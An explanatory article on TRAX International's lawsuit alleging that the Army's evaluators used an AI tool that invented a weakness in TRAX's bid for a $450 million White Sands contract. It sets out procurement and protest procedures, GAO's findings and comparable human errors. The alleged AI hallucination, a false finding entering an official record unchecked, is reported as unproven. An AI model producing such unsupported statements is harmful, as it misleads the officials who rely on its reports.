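# The TRAX lawsuit over AI in a $450 million Army contract evaluation

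## How the Army chooses a contractor and how a losing bidder can object

In late July 2026, TRAX International Corporation, a military support contractor based in Las Vegas, sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims over an Army contract worth roughly $450 million. The Army had awarded the contract, for mission support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, to a rival, Southwest Range Services. TRAX wants the court to order the Army to reevaluate the bids. According to Washington Technology's early August article *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), TRAX alleges that the Army used an AI tool that made up information more than once, and that one fabrication entered the record as a flaw in TRAX's bid because no evaluator checked it.

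TRAX had already lost once at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress that hears challenges to contract awards. The Army conceded there that it had assigned the flaw in error, but GAO found in *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) that the mistake had not hurt TRAX's chances. Nobody outside the Army knows how the mistake arose, and AI's role in the evaluation is so far only an allegation. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports the Army's position that the official who chose the winner did not use AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX replies that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluators working under that official did. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit for Defense One's article *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*

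TRAX calls the flaw a "classic AI hallucination," which points to a language model, an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from patterns in a very large body of writing. Given a proposal and a list of criteria, a language model can draft an evaluation. An essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog describes hypothetical tools that would identify strengths and weaknesses and write the whole assessment. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the document it is supposed to describe. Because the model produces likely text, it can write a false sentence about a proposal that reads as smoothly as a true one.

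### From the solicitation to the board's report

Federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Part 15 covers negotiated competitions, in which officials compare written proposals and may talk to the bidders before deciding. For Army purchases, the Department of Defense's *PGI 215.3* also directs buyers to Source Selection Procedures dated August 2022, and the Army has its own supplement. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) All of these texts are changing. Under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), contracting officers switched to a rewritten part 15 on March 16, 2026. The Army had asked for bids at White Sands almost ten months earlier, and it ran that competition under the older text described here.

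A competition starts with the solicitation, the government's published request for proposals, which sets out what bidders must submit and how the agency will judge it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026) requires the solicitation to list every factor that will affect the award, with its relative importance. The solicitation must also state whether the factors other than price, taken together, count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. Agencies usually express the weights in phrases like these, seldom as percentages. Price is nearly always a factor and, on large contracts, so is past performance. Officials may judge bids only on what the solicitation lists, so a bidder can object if the agency rewards a rival for something else.

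Proposals then go to the Source Selection Evaluation Board (the evaluation board). The U.S. Army's *Chapter 3 Evaluation and Decision Process* describes its work. The evaluators first receive training on the solicitation and on how to document their reasons. A contracting officer, the official who runs the purchase, checks each proposal for missing parts. Each evaluator then reads the proposal alone, compares it with the criteria and writes down findings.

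Every later step depends on these findings, and the procedures define each one. A strength is a feature that has merit, or exceeds a requirement, in a way that will help the government during the contract. A weakness is a flaw that raises the risk of unsuccessful performance. Evaluators call a strength or weakness "significant" when the benefit or risk is appreciably larger. A proposal has a deficiency if it materially fails to meet a requirement, or if several significant weaknesses together make the risk of unsuccessful performance unacceptable.

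Next, the evaluators for each factor meet and try to agree on a rating and the findings that support it. The Army's chapter calls for "a meeting of the minds" and does not count an average of their individual ratings as agreement. If they cannot agree without unreasonably delaying the competition, the report includes both the majority view and the dissent. The person in charge of each factor writes a summary, and the board's chair assembles a report on each proposal with its price, ratings and findings. The board does not normally compare bidders or recommend a winner unless the selecting official asks.

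In principle, a false finding reaches the report only if the evaluator who wrote it, the colleagues who met to agree on it and the chair who included it all miss the error. Each of them can check the finding against the proposal, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that any of them will, since a colleague can agree to a well-written sentence without rereading the page it describes.

The ratings summarize the findings. The Department of Defense requires standard rating criteria, according to AcqNotes's summary, *DoD Source Selection Procedures*. For technical factors, the scale runs from blue (outstanding) through purple (good), green (acceptable) and yellow (marginal) to red (unacceptable). *DOD revamps source selection process* (Lohfeld, 2016) describes an earlier edition of the procedures, in which a proposal needed at least one strength to be rated purple. Two proposals can both be rated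 blue when one has twice as many strengths as the other, so the official who decides has to read the findings behind the ratings.

The U.S. Army's *Appendix* (2024), the full supplement from which the chapter comes, lets contractors and academics advise the evaluators, but they may not determine ratings or rankings. The Army must tell bidders in advance that such advisers will take part and get the bidders' consent before showing the advisers proprietary material.

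### Who decides, and on what

Between the board's first report and the decision, the contracting officer may open discussions with the bidders who remain in contention. The officer must raise deficiencies and significant weaknesses, and the bidders can then revise their proposals. The FAR encourages but does not require the officer to raise lesser points. The Army expects discussions in purchases of $100 million or more, though an agency may skip them if the solicitation warned that it might. Discussions are one of a bidder's few chances to catch a false finding before it affects the decision. If the officer doesn't raise an ordinary weakness, the bidder may learn of it only after losing.

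For purchases of $100 million or more, the Army's supplement also calls for a Source Selection Advisory Council of senior officials, except where the award goes to the lowest-priced acceptable proposal. The council compares the proposals in writing and recommends an award. The Source Selection Authority (here, the selecting official) makes the choice. In purchases above $100 million, that official cannot be the contracting officer.

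The selecting official may use reports and analyses that other people prepared. Under the FAR, the decision must still represent that official's "independent judgment," and a document in the file must give the reasons, including what the government gets for any extra money. But in a competition of this size, the official is unlikely to reread every proposal in full, and so exercises judgment on the board's findings. In the passages of its complaint that Federal News Network quoted, TRAX argues that the official at White Sands "simply adopted" those findings. If that is right, the Army's assurance about the official does not settle whether the board used AI.

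### Paying more for the better bid

The White Sands competition used a best-value tradeoff, which lets the government choose a higher-priced proposal. Under *Subpart 15.1* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the perceived benefits of that proposal must "merit the additional cost," and the government must record its reasoning in the file.

In a hypothetical case, an Army base wants a company to run its vehicle workshops, and the solicitation makes staffing significantly more important than price. Cedar bids $40 million and Dover bids $43 million. The board gives Dover a significant strength because its mechanics already hold certificates for the base's vehicles. It gives Cedar a strength for its training program, and a weakness because it thinks Cedar's plan would leave the workshops short of staff for the first month.

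The selecting official must decide whether Dover's advantages are worth $3 million. One official might pay the premium because certified mechanics will return vehicles to service faster for the life of the contract. Another, reading the same file, might find Cedar good enough and save the money. Either decision can stand if the reasons follow from the findings and the published weights. The official doesn't have to put a dollar figure on each strength, but may not choose Dover merely because a blue rating outranks a purple one, or credit it for something the solicitation left out.

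Suppose, though, that the board misread Cedar's plan, which had a full crew from the first day. Dover still has its certified mechanics and still costs $3 million more, but its advantage over Cedar is smaller. If the official paid the premium for the mechanics, correcting the error probably wouldn't change the choice. If the official paid it to avoid a month of idle workshops, the reason for choosing Dover is gone. A bidder that objects must show what lawyers call competitive prejudice, meaning that the error damaged a real chance of winning.

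A large price gap does not by itself make a tradeoff unreasonable, as a contract TRAX won against the same competitor shows. In a competition to support three Army test centers, the Army chose TRAX at $780 million over Southwest Range at $725 million. Southwest Range protested that the Army had improperly disregarded the savings. Bloomberg Government's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026) reports that GAO disagreed, because the Army had reasonably concluded that TRAX's advantages in management, the most important factor, justified paying $55 million more.

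### Two places to protest

The Army must notify losing bidders in writing within three days of an award. A bidder that requests a debriefing within three days of receiving that notice is entitled to one, and the Army should hold it within five days of the request if practicable. In the debriefing, the Army explains how it rated the bidder's proposal and why the bidder lost. A company that still thinks the award was wrong can file a bid protest, which is a legal challenge to the award or to the terms of the competition. It can ask the Army to reconsider, but disputes over contracts of this size usually go to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims.

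Lawyers in GAO's office of general counsel decide the case, mostly on paper. The agency produces the relevant evaluation records, the protester comments on them, and GAO must rule within 100 days. The main attraction for a bidder is the automatic pause. Under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, the agency must suspend the contract if GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing. The agency can override the pause only if it finds in writing that the government's best interests, or urgent and compelling circumstances, require the work to continue. A company that holds the old contract often gains from a pause, because the agency may extend its work in the meantime. At White Sands, Southwest Range was both the existing contractor and the winner, so TRAX had no such income to protect.

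GAO can only recommend what an agency should do, but agencies nearly always follow its recommendations, partly because GAO reports refusals to Congress. In 2023, TRAX won a GAO protest over a testing support contract of nearly $641 million at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. GAO recommended that the Army request revised bids, redo the tradeoff, and end the existing award if a different company won, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trax Wins Protest of $641 Million Army Testing Support Contract* (2023).

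The Court of Federal Claims is a federal trial court in Washington. A single judge decides the case, no statute sets a deadline for the ruling, and the judge's orders bind the agency. Either side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. TRAX has litigated in this court before. Judge Elaine Kaplan's *Opinion and Order* in that earlier case dealt with the Army's decision to exclude TRAX from a competition for support services at White Sands.

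Filing in court does not stop the contract unless the bidder also asks for an injunction and persuades the judge to grant one. The law firm Pillsbury describes a case in which a company called Marathon failed to get a preliminary injunction against the Marine Corps and then lost on the merits. In March 2026 the court agreed with the contractor Noblis that the Navy had wrongly credited a competitor with the past performance of that competitor's parent company, but the $103 million award stood because Noblis had not specifically asked for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Solute's $103 Million Navy Award Stands Despite Evaluation Flaw* (2026).

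A company that loses at GAO can still go to court. The judge reviews the agency's decision directly, asking broadly whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, and is not bound by GAO's conclusion. GAO dismisses a protest once the same matter is before a court, so a company that wants both reviews has to start at GAO. There, the protester's lawyers can see the agency's records under a protective order and later use what they found to build the court case. TRAX uses the records the Army gave GAO to argue that the file does not show whether a person or a tool identified Southwest Range's strengths.

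Going to court after GAO denies a protest takes time, and the longer the winning contractor has been at work, the more disruption a judge has to weigh before stopping it. GAO denied TRAX's protest on May 14, 2026, which ended any automatic pause, and released the decision on May 20. Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) reported that Southwest Range was then "cleared to perform." TRAX filed its complaint about ten weeks after the denial.

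## How the Army scored the two White Sands bids

White Sands Missile Range is the Department of Defense's largest open-air land test range. The military tests missiles, munitions, unmanned systems, directed-energy weapons and countermeasures there. The contract TRAX lost covers engineering support for the White Sands Test Center, a tenant on the range. *W51EW726CA001*, a record on the federal contracting data site HigherGov, lists fabrication, management of the ammunition supply point, test-day support, and help with facilities such as environmental test chambers. HigherGov estimates an average workforce equal to 426 full-time employees.

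The contract is cost-plus-fixed-fee, which means the Army reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee whose dollar amount the two sides set at the start. The contractor earns no extra fee by spending more, but the Army carries most of the risk of cost overruns. The bid prices were therefore estimates, and TRAX's lower figure was not a promise to do the work for that sum. According to GAO, the contract begins with a three-month phase-in and a nine-month base period. The Army can then add four one-year options and a final six-month extension, for a total of five and a half years.

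### From TRAX to Southwest Range

TRAX previously did this work under a White Sands support contract that it won in November 2006 and held for about 13 years. HigherGov puts that contract's potential value at $1.03 billion. In 2018, while choosing a successor, the Army removed TRAX from the competitive range, the group of bidders still in contention. Washington Technology's *Two battle to remain in White Sands range competition* (2018) reported that TRAX and another excluded bidder, AECOM's URS Federal Services, filed separate protests at GAO that October. TRAX then challenged its exclusion in the Court of Federal Claims, where Kaplan issued her opinion in 2019.

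TRAX lost the White Sands work despite the lawsuit. On August 30, 2019, the Department of Defense announced that Southwest Range had won the $377 million replacement contract from among six bids. Southwest Range took over the work that December. HigherGov's *W9115119C0008* shows that this contract was due to end in August 2024. The next competition ran late, and in its *Notice of Intent to Sole Source* the Army said it intended to extend Southwest Range's work by up to 18 months without competition. The end date later moved to August 31, 2026. When the Army asked for new bids, Southwest Range had been doing the work for about five and a half years.

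### What the solicitation rewarded

The Army issued the solicitation on May 23, 2025, amended it three times and received three bids. It would select the winner through a best-value tradeoff using four factors. Mission capability was significantly more important than past performance, which was more important than small business participation. Those three together were significantly more important than cost/price.

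Mission capability had two subfactors: management and staffing, which was significantly more important, and continuity of operations. For management and staffing, the Army asked for the résumés of key personnel, an organizational chart, and a plan for recruiting and keeping workers. Bidders also had to explain how they would find specialists at short notice when the workload rose. For continuity of operations, they had to show how they would take over without interrupting tests, which staff would be ready to start, and how they would bring existing employees and their knowledge into the new contract.

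A company already doing the work can answer the continuity questions more easily. Southwest Range could describe people and systems it had in place, while TRAX had to describe how it would take over the work. The Army had good reason to care about continuity, because changing contractors risks disruption. But some of Southwest Range's lead on continuity probably came from holding the old contract.

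### The ratings and the decision

GAO published the Army's ratings of the two bids, with the findings behind the mission capability scores.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission capability** | Blue (outstanding) | Blue (outstanding) |
| Management and staffing | Blue (outstanding): 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Blue (outstanding): 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Purple (good): 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Blue (outstanding): 3 significant strengths |
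| **Past performance** | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| **Small business participation** | Blue (outstanding) | Blue (outstanding) |
| **Evaluated cost/price** | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The two bids' ratings differ only in the less important half of mission capability, but the findings differ more. Southwest Range received five significant strengths and four strengths, while TRAX received one significant strength, four strengths and one weakness. The Army later conceded that the weakness finding was an error.

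The selecting official concluded that the matching blue ratings for mission capability concealed a meaningful difference. He noted how many strengths each bid had received under each subfactor, then wrote that the details of Southwest Range's strengths were notable and gave examples. He saw no meaningful distinction between the companies on past performance or small business participation. That left him to decide whether Southwest Range's advantage in mission capability justified paying about $29.4 million more, or 7 percent above TRAX's price. (GAO's decision prints the gap as $29,379,878, which is $40 more than the difference between its two prices.)

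He decided that it did, citing the weight the solicitation gave to mission capability and to the non-price factors together. Those weights allowed him to pay more but did not require him to.

### Why the contract has several values

The $449.4 million in the table is an evaluated price, which the Army calculated to compare the bids. Bloomberg Tax used that figure, and Defense One rounded it to $450 million. The Department of Defense announced a lower amount, $445,943,100, in *Contracts for Feb. 9, 2026* (2026). HigherGov lists the contract as worth up to $402,299,041 over five years from July 18, 2026.

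HigherGov does not explain its lower figure, but the six-month extension at the end of the contract would account for most of the gap. The site's record covers five years, with $61 million for the first and about $341 million for the other four, or $85 million a year. Adding half a year at that rate brings the total to roughly $445 million, close to the announced amount. This suggests the announced amount includes the extension, but the announced completion date of July 17, 2031 is the end of the fifth year, before any extension would begin.

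The remaining $3.4 million difference between the announced and evaluated amounts may come from how agencies compare cost-plus bids. They often replace a bidder's cost estimate with their own estimate of the probable cost. The Army did so in the competition for three test centers that TRAX won, according to GAO's *Southwest Range Services, LLC* (2026). That award also had two published values. GovCon Wire reported it at $727 million, while the evaluated price was $780 million for seven and a half years, including a six-month extension. Prorated to seven years, the evaluated price is $728 million, so the $727 million figure seems to exclude the extension.

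The Army has not committed to spending any of these amounts. When it announced the White Sands award, it had obligated only about $3.1 million. Totals can also grow. Southwest Range's previous contract was announced at $377 million, and its potential value has since reached $558.7 million, according to HigherGov.

### How GAO checked the strengths

At GAO, TRAX challenged both the credit the Army had given Southwest Range and the weakness the Army had assigned to TRAX. GAO reviews whether an agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation. It does not rescore bids, and a protester cannot win just by disagreeing with the agency's judgment. But GAO's lawyers do read the proposals, and for three of the disputed significant strengths they compared the Army's finding with the text of Southwest Range's proposal.

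The Army had credited Southwest Range with proposing to keep 100 percent of the existing workforce. TRAX pointed to a passage in the proposal that gave a retention rate of 97 percent. GAO found that this figure was the share of the previous contractor's staff that Southwest Range had retained when it took over in December 2019. A chart in the same section showed 3 percent attrition on the first day of that contract. For the new contract, the proposal said that the company's priority was "to retain the entire incumbent workforce."

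TRAX also disputed the significant strength the Army gave Southwest Range for its "minimal and streamlined layers of management." It argued that its own structure was leaner because it had proposed fewer labor hours for its program management office. To prove unequal treatment, TRAX had to show that the Army withheld credit for a feature nearly identical to one it had rewarded in Southwest Range's bid. GAO compared the organizational charts. At Southwest Range, every department responsible for the main work reported directly to the program manager, while at TRAX several of those departments reported first to a deputy. An office can use fewer hours and still have more layers of management, so the lower hours did not show that TRAX's structure was leaner.

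The third dispute concerned the Project Cost Management System, a government-owned system that every bidder had to use. TRAX argued that the Army had credited Southwest Range simply for meeting that requirement. GAO read the Army's finding as credit for how Southwest Range would use the system together with other tools for preserving knowledge, including central libraries of standard procedures and a training system, to keep work going without interruption. The solicitation had said that the Army would assess how bidders minimized interruptions. GAO's reading fits the text of the finding, although part of the benefit was that Southwest Range's staff would not have to change systems because the company was already doing the job.

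TRAX later claimed, according to Defense One, that AI hallucinated multiple times during the evaluation. In all three examples, GAO traced the Army's praise to something Southwest Range had proposed, so those findings are unlikely to have been invented, whether a person or a tool drafted them. GAO said it also reviewed TRAX's other objections to the management and staffing strengths, but it did not publish its reasoning on each one.

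### Conflict of interest and past performance

TRAX also argued that Southwest Range could not be an impartial tester. Southwest Range is a joint venture of Systems Application and Technologies, Amentum Services and EWA Warrior Services. EWA Warrior Services belongs to Sigma Defense, which makes military communications equipment. TRAX said that Sigma and its EWA businesses made the kinds of products that White Sands tests, so Southwest Range could end up judging its own affiliates' equipment.

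The Army assigned the contracting officer for the existing White Sands contract to investigate. She obtained sworn statements from executives at two of the joint venture's members, and a list of everything that Sigma and the EWA businesses had delivered to the Department of Defense since Sigma bought EWA in April 2024. Staff from the Army's test command checked the list and found no evidence that Southwest Range had tested anything on it. The Army's staff confirmed the main points of the executives' statements, which would have been weak evidence alone because their companies stood to gain from the award. GAO found no clear evidence that the investigation was unreasonable and rejected the objection.

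On past performance, TRAX compared government reviews of its own work at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona with reviews of Southwest Range's work at White Sands. Nearly all of TRAX's ratings were "exceptional," while about half of Southwest Range's were. GAO still accepted the Army's view that the difference was not meaningful. Neither company had a rating below "satisfactory," and in June 2025 an Army official overseeing the White Sands work had given Southwest Range the highest mark in every area.

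TRAX also objected that the Army had credited Southwest Range with contracts performed by related companies. GAO did not rule on whether this was proper. When the selecting official compared the two records, he had relied on TRAX's Yuma contract and Southwest Range's existing White Sands contract, so GAO saw no reasonable possibility that the related companies' contracts had hurt TRAX.

TRAX dropped two more allegations during the protest, one about the Army's cost evaluation and one that the chair of the evaluation board was biased against TRAX. GAO dismissed another claim, that Southwest Range lacked an adequate accounting system, as factually and legally insufficient.

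### The test-center contract, with the companies' roles reversed

On January 9, 2026, a month before the Army announced the White Sands award, GAO ruled for TRAX in the test-center case. TRAX was the existing contractor there, and Southwest Range was the cheaper challenger. The Army rated both companies outstanding for management, but on the transition plan it rated TRAX outstanding and Southwest Range only acceptable. It paid a premium of about 7.7 percent to keep TRAX, close to the 7 percent it later agreed to pay to keep Southwest Range at White Sands. In both competitions, the existing contractor won at the higher price and had the better rating for continuity or transition.

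Southwest Range's arguments also resembled the ones TRAX would soon make. It complained that TRAX had received a significant strength for university partnerships, while its own had earned nothing. GAO compared the proposals and found TRAX's more detailed. TRAX had described work with seven colleges and universities around Yuma, and the Army's evaluators noted that one program had led directly to the hiring of 25 engineers.

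Southwest Range did identify a real error. In a review of TRAX's last year at White Sands, the government wrote that the company had lost more than 320 items of government property over 13 years, worth about $251,000, and called its property management inadequate. The Army's past performance evaluators copied this criticism into their report without discussing it. The evaluation board then wrote that those evaluators had found nothing negative. The Army also conceded that it had recorded two of TRAX's ratings as "exceptional" when they were "very good" in the review.

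GAO ruled that overlooking the criticism had not deprived Southwest Range of a substantial chance of winning. The review had still rated TRAX's management "very good," and the evaluators considered TRAX's existing test-center contract enough by itself to justify high confidence. TRAX therefore kept a $780 million contract because Southwest Range could not show competitive prejudice, the same requirement that defeated TRAX's own White Sands protest four months later. GAO's January decision contains no suggestion that anyone used AI in that evaluation. Careless reading and copying would explain both mistakes, so a false statement in an Army evaluation is, by itself, weak evidence that AI wrote it.

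## The false weakness and the claim that AI wrote it

The weakness concerned the contractor employees already working at White Sands. If TRAX had won, it would have needed to hire many of them from Southwest Range and fit them into its own departments. The solicitation called this the "realignment of incumbent personnel."

According to GAO's one-sentence description, the evaluators gave TRAX a weakness for proposing to realign these employees by mirroring the range's organizational structure. Presumably this means setting up departments that match the Army's and moving each worker into the corresponding one. GAO did not publish the evaluators' wording or say why they saw a risk. They may have thought the proposal showed where employees would end up but not how tests would continue while they moved.

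TRAX told GAO that it had proposed nothing of the kind. Its proposal used "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and nothing in the part about realignment suggested such a plan. GAO does not identify the other section, but it was likely the description of TRAX's management, because TRAX also told GAO that it had explained how its managers matched parts of the required work and dealt with particular Army staff.

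In its later complaint to the court, TRAX says the weakness contains "made-up references to TRAX's proposal." That is hard to reconcile with what it told GAO. If the evaluators, or a tool, had invented the idea of mirroring, it would be an odd coincidence for the word to appear elsewhere in the bid. More probably, the evaluators or the tool took a real phrase out of context and treated a passing remark as TRAX's plan for the workforce. Either way, the finding is false and would mislead an official who does not reread the proposal.

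But "references" could also mean citations. If the evaluators' text cited a paragraph that does not exist, or quoted words TRAX never wrote, then part of the finding was invented. Whether it was depends on the exact wording, which is not public.

### What the Army has admitted and what it has not answered

The Army admitted in its brief to GAO that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness, and called this a "harmless error." Federal News Network attributes the phrase "harmless error" to GAO, but GAO was quoting the Army. GAO did agree that the mistake had not cost TRAX a real chance of winning. Washington Technology describes a slightly broader concession, that the record does not support the weakness. The Army does not say in either account who wrote the finding, how the mistake happened, or whether any of the text was invented.

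The Army also says that the selecting official did not use AI to evaluate proposals. That denial does not cover the evaluation board, which normally drafts the findings. GAO noted that the official recounted the weakness along with the other findings when he compared the two bids, so neither he nor the board caught the mistake.

The only information about the board itself is TRAX's statement that the Army "refused to say" whether it relied on AI. The press reports do not specify what TRAX asked or when. GAO's public decision never mentions AI. None of the claims that TRAX withdrew or GAO dismissed concerned AI, though GAO also reviewed other "collateral arguments" that it did not describe. GAO therefore neither accepted nor rejected the theory that TRAX has now taken to court.

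The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, another part of the Department of Defense, gave a fuller answer when a bidder raised the same suspicion. In GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026), Salient had lost its bid for an order to modernize the government's background investigation system. It alleged that the agency had improperly relied on AI, rather than its own evaluators, to judge the bids. The agency attested that "human evaluators" had assessed them. Salient did not respond, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it without deciding whether it was true.

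The Army could presumably have given the same assurance about its board if it was true. Its silence is some evidence that the answer is awkward, but it could also have innocent explanations. Government lawyers seldom volunteer more than a case requires, and the Army had a simpler defense in arguing that the error made no difference. It may also not know whether each evaluator used AI. Even the assurance in Salient's case doesn't rule out AI use, since a human evaluator can consult a chatbot's summary while assessing a bid.

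TRAX first infers from this that a language model produced the false weakness. Federal News Network quotes the complaint as saying that the weakness "appears to be" a classic AI hallucination, while Defense One leaves out that qualification and reports the suit as saying that it is one. TRAX also says that no one on the board checked the finding before sending it to the selecting official. That claim is plausible whoever wrote the finding, because a reader who looked for the mirroring plan in the section on realignment would not have found it.

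The second inference concerns the strengths the Army credited to Southwest Range. TRAX says the record "does not explain" whether a board member or "the Army's AI tool" identified them, though in the quoted passages it does not say that AI wrote them. It raises the point because judges give weight to an agency's "judgments and discretion, not algorithms." This argument depends on who made the findings, so it could hold even if every strength was accurate. But it is weak evidence of further hallucinations, because GAO found support in the proposal for the three strengths it discussed in detail.

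### The unexplained "AI tool"

The phrase "the Army's AI tool" implies that the Army used one, which the Army has not confirmed. The quoted passages do not name the tool or explain how TRAX knows the board had one. TRAX may have evidence the public cannot see, since its lawyers read the evaluation records under GAO's protective order. It may also have taken the Army's refusal to answer as confirmation.

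The Army wanted such a tool. On February 5, 2025, fifteen weeks before it asked for bids at White Sands, it released a call to companies titled *AI Enabled Source Selection Solution for Contract Proposal Evaluation* (2025) through a federal program that pays small businesses to develop new technology. This suggests the Army did not yet have the tool, or at least not in the form it wanted. The call makes it more believable that Army evaluators were open to using AI by the time the White Sands bids came in that July, but it doesn't connect any product to this board.

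A notice in the solicitation would be better evidence, and some military buyers include one. The law firm Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice in which US Special Operations Command told bidders it might use AI for "summarizing proposal content" and "highlighting areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk." The command added that only government personnel would make the final judgments. If the White Sands board worked this way, a tool could have suggested the false weakness and a person approved it.

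No such notice has been found for White Sands. The public announcement in SAM Daily's *MISSION SUPPORT SERVICES* (2025) refers bidders to the attached request for proposals. GovSignals' *MISSION SUPPORT SERVICES* summarizes the purchase without mentioning AI and lists the attached files, which include three versions of Section L (what bidders must submit), two versions of Section M (how the Army will judge it), and two sets of questions and answers. An AI notice would most likely be in one of these files. The third and last amendment is unlikely to contain one, because according to BidNet Direct's *W51EW7-25-R-A003 AMENDMENT 0003* its purpose was to correct how the government's purchasing system had categorized the first two.

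GAO quoted Sections L and M at length without mentioning AI, and none of the press reports on the lawsuit describes a notice to bidders about it, though TRAX would have had good reason to cite one. The Army therefore probably gave no notice. Board members could still have used AI, since an evaluator can open a chatbot whether or not the solicitation warned bidders.

### A similar mistake with no AI allegation

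Four months before it ruled on White Sands, GAO dealt with another false finding about what a bidder had written. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was hiring a contractor to provide intelligence analysis for US Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Nine companies bid, and General Dynamics Information Technology won at about $815 million. Two of the losing bidders protested, and GAO ruled for both in *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026).

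The bidders presented their technical proposals orally, answering three multi-part questions and a test scenario, while DIA recorded them. SOS International (SOSi) received the same "high confidence" rating as the winner and one negative finding. One question was about its expertise with systems that carry video in the field. The evaluators wrote that SOSi had answered by citing CENTRIXS, a group of networks for sharing classified information. They believed SOSi meant the version built for the coalition in Afghanistan, which had been out of service for more than eight years.

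GAO's lawyers listened to SOSi's four-and-a-half-minute answer to that question and heard no mention of CENTRIXS or Afghanistan. The head of DIA's evaluation team had repeated the claim in a declaration during the protest, but DIA could not point to any part of the recording that supported it.

Washington Technology's *Recordings prove DIA wrong in $814M intelligence contract protest* reported SOSi's argument that it had never mentioned the CENTRIXS network in its presentation, and added that GAO could not find any mention of it either. But in a footnote to the full decision, GAO notes that SOSi acknowledged naming CENTRIXS once. About four minutes after it finished the video question, while answering a different one about solving information technology problems, SOSi gave CENTRIXS as an example of a network it could help maintain. General Dynamics argued that this remark justified the finding.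 DIA never relied on it, and GAO doubted that the remark would have helped DIA, because offering to maintain a network is different from relying on an obsolete one to show expertise with video.

The DIA case closely resembles White Sands. In both, the bidder used a term once, and the evaluators treated it as the answer to a question the bidder had addressed elsewhere in different words. But GAO's DIA decision contains no allegation that anyone used AI. DIA said its evaluators had "debated" whether SOSi meant CENTRIXS in general or the Afghan version, which sounds like people arguing over their notes. A tool that summarized a transcript could have started the confusion, but nothing in the decision suggests that the evaluators used one.

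The same evaluators also wrongly faulted Amentum, the existing contractor, because its training approach contained no "mention of intent to upskill" the current workforce. On the recording, Amentum spoke of upskilling within the first five minutes. The selecting official had cited the false finding about SOSi as a reason for having less confidence in the company. GAO recommended that DIA evaluate the proposals again and make a new decision.

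This makes it difficult to call the White Sands weakness a "classic" AI error. Language models do attach real phrases to the wrong part of a document, but experienced evaluators seem to do the same under ordinary conditions. An evaluator at White Sands might have noted the mirroring remark while reading about management and then, days later, written it up under continuity. Or the evaluator might have read TRAX's structure as, in effect, its workforce plan, a reading the Army later decided it couldn't defend.

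The error may also have been a human copying mistake. The Army received three proposals, and someone may have pasted a finding about another bidder's mirroring plan into the wrong report. Such a mistake is plausible because the Army recorded two of TRAX's past performance ratings incorrectly in the test-center competition.

### How far the error points to AI

The inference can be expressed in numbers, but nobody has measured the inputs. **The values below are all invented** only to show how the reasoning works.

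Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 evaluations of large contracts, the board uses AI to help draft its findings. Suppose also that 30 percent of those AI-assisted evaluations contain at least one finding that the proposal doesn't support, compared with 15 percent of the other 800. That gives 60 faulty evaluations with AI and 120 without. For someone who knows nothing else about an evaluation, learning that it contains an unsupported finding should raise the estimated chance that the board used AI from 20 percent to 33 percent (60 out of 180). It is still more likely that the board did not use AI.

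Other inputs give very different answers:

| Boards using AI | Evaluations with an unsupported finding, if the board used AI | Evaluations with an unsupported finding, if it did not | Chance that a board with such a finding used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 15% | 33% |
| 20% | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 67% |

The result depends heavily on how common AI use was among Army boards in late 2025, and one bad finding is almost no evidence of that. If half of all boards were already using AI, TRAX's suspicion would be reasonable even before anyone had found an error, but if only one in twenty was, the suspicion would still be weak after an ordinary mistake.

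Even if the board used AI, a person may have written this weakness, because evaluators who use AI also make their own mistakes. Suppose that people wrote the bad finding in half of the 60 faulty AI-assisted evaluations. AI would then be responsible in 30 of the 180 cases, or one in six. TRAX's hallucination claim depends on AI having written the weakness, but its complaint that the Army won't say who identified the strengths does not.

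Other kinds of evidence could change the estimate more than the error does. Bayes' rule, the formula behind these figures, takes the odds that a theory is true and multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the theory is true than if it is false. In the first example, the odds that the board used AI start at 1 to 4. An unsupported finding is twice as likely if the board used AI, so the odds become 1 to 2, which is the same 33 percent.

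Suppose an agency is three times as likely to refuse to answer a question about AI if its board used AI than if it didn't. The Army's refusal would then raise the odds that its board used AI to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent. The factor of three is invented, like the other numbers here, and one agency's plain answer in Salient's case is not enough to estimate it. But the example suggests that the silence TRAX describes may be better evidence of AI use than the mistake it found.

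The wording of the weakness could matter more than either. People often misplace phrases, but they rarely cite a paragraph number that does not exist or invent a whole quotation. If a detail like that were 20 times as likely when the board had used AI, it would raise the odds of AI use from 1:4 to 5:1, or 83 percent. This detail replaces the plain error in the calculation, since including both would count the same mistake twice. With only a misplaced phrase as evidence, TRAX can fairly ask whether AI wrote the weakness, but the claim remains unproven.

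### The records that would identify the author

The Army's procedures, under which each evaluator writes down findings before the group meets, should have left a trail. If the White Sands board followed them, the first appearance of the mirroring claim should be traceable to a particular person on a particular day. The most useful records would be:

- The evaluators' individual worksheets on TRAX's proposal, with their dates. A rough note about mirroring in one evaluator's own words would point strongly to a human mistake.
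- The drafts and version history of the board's report, which could identify the account that entered the weakness and whether the text arrived in one piece.
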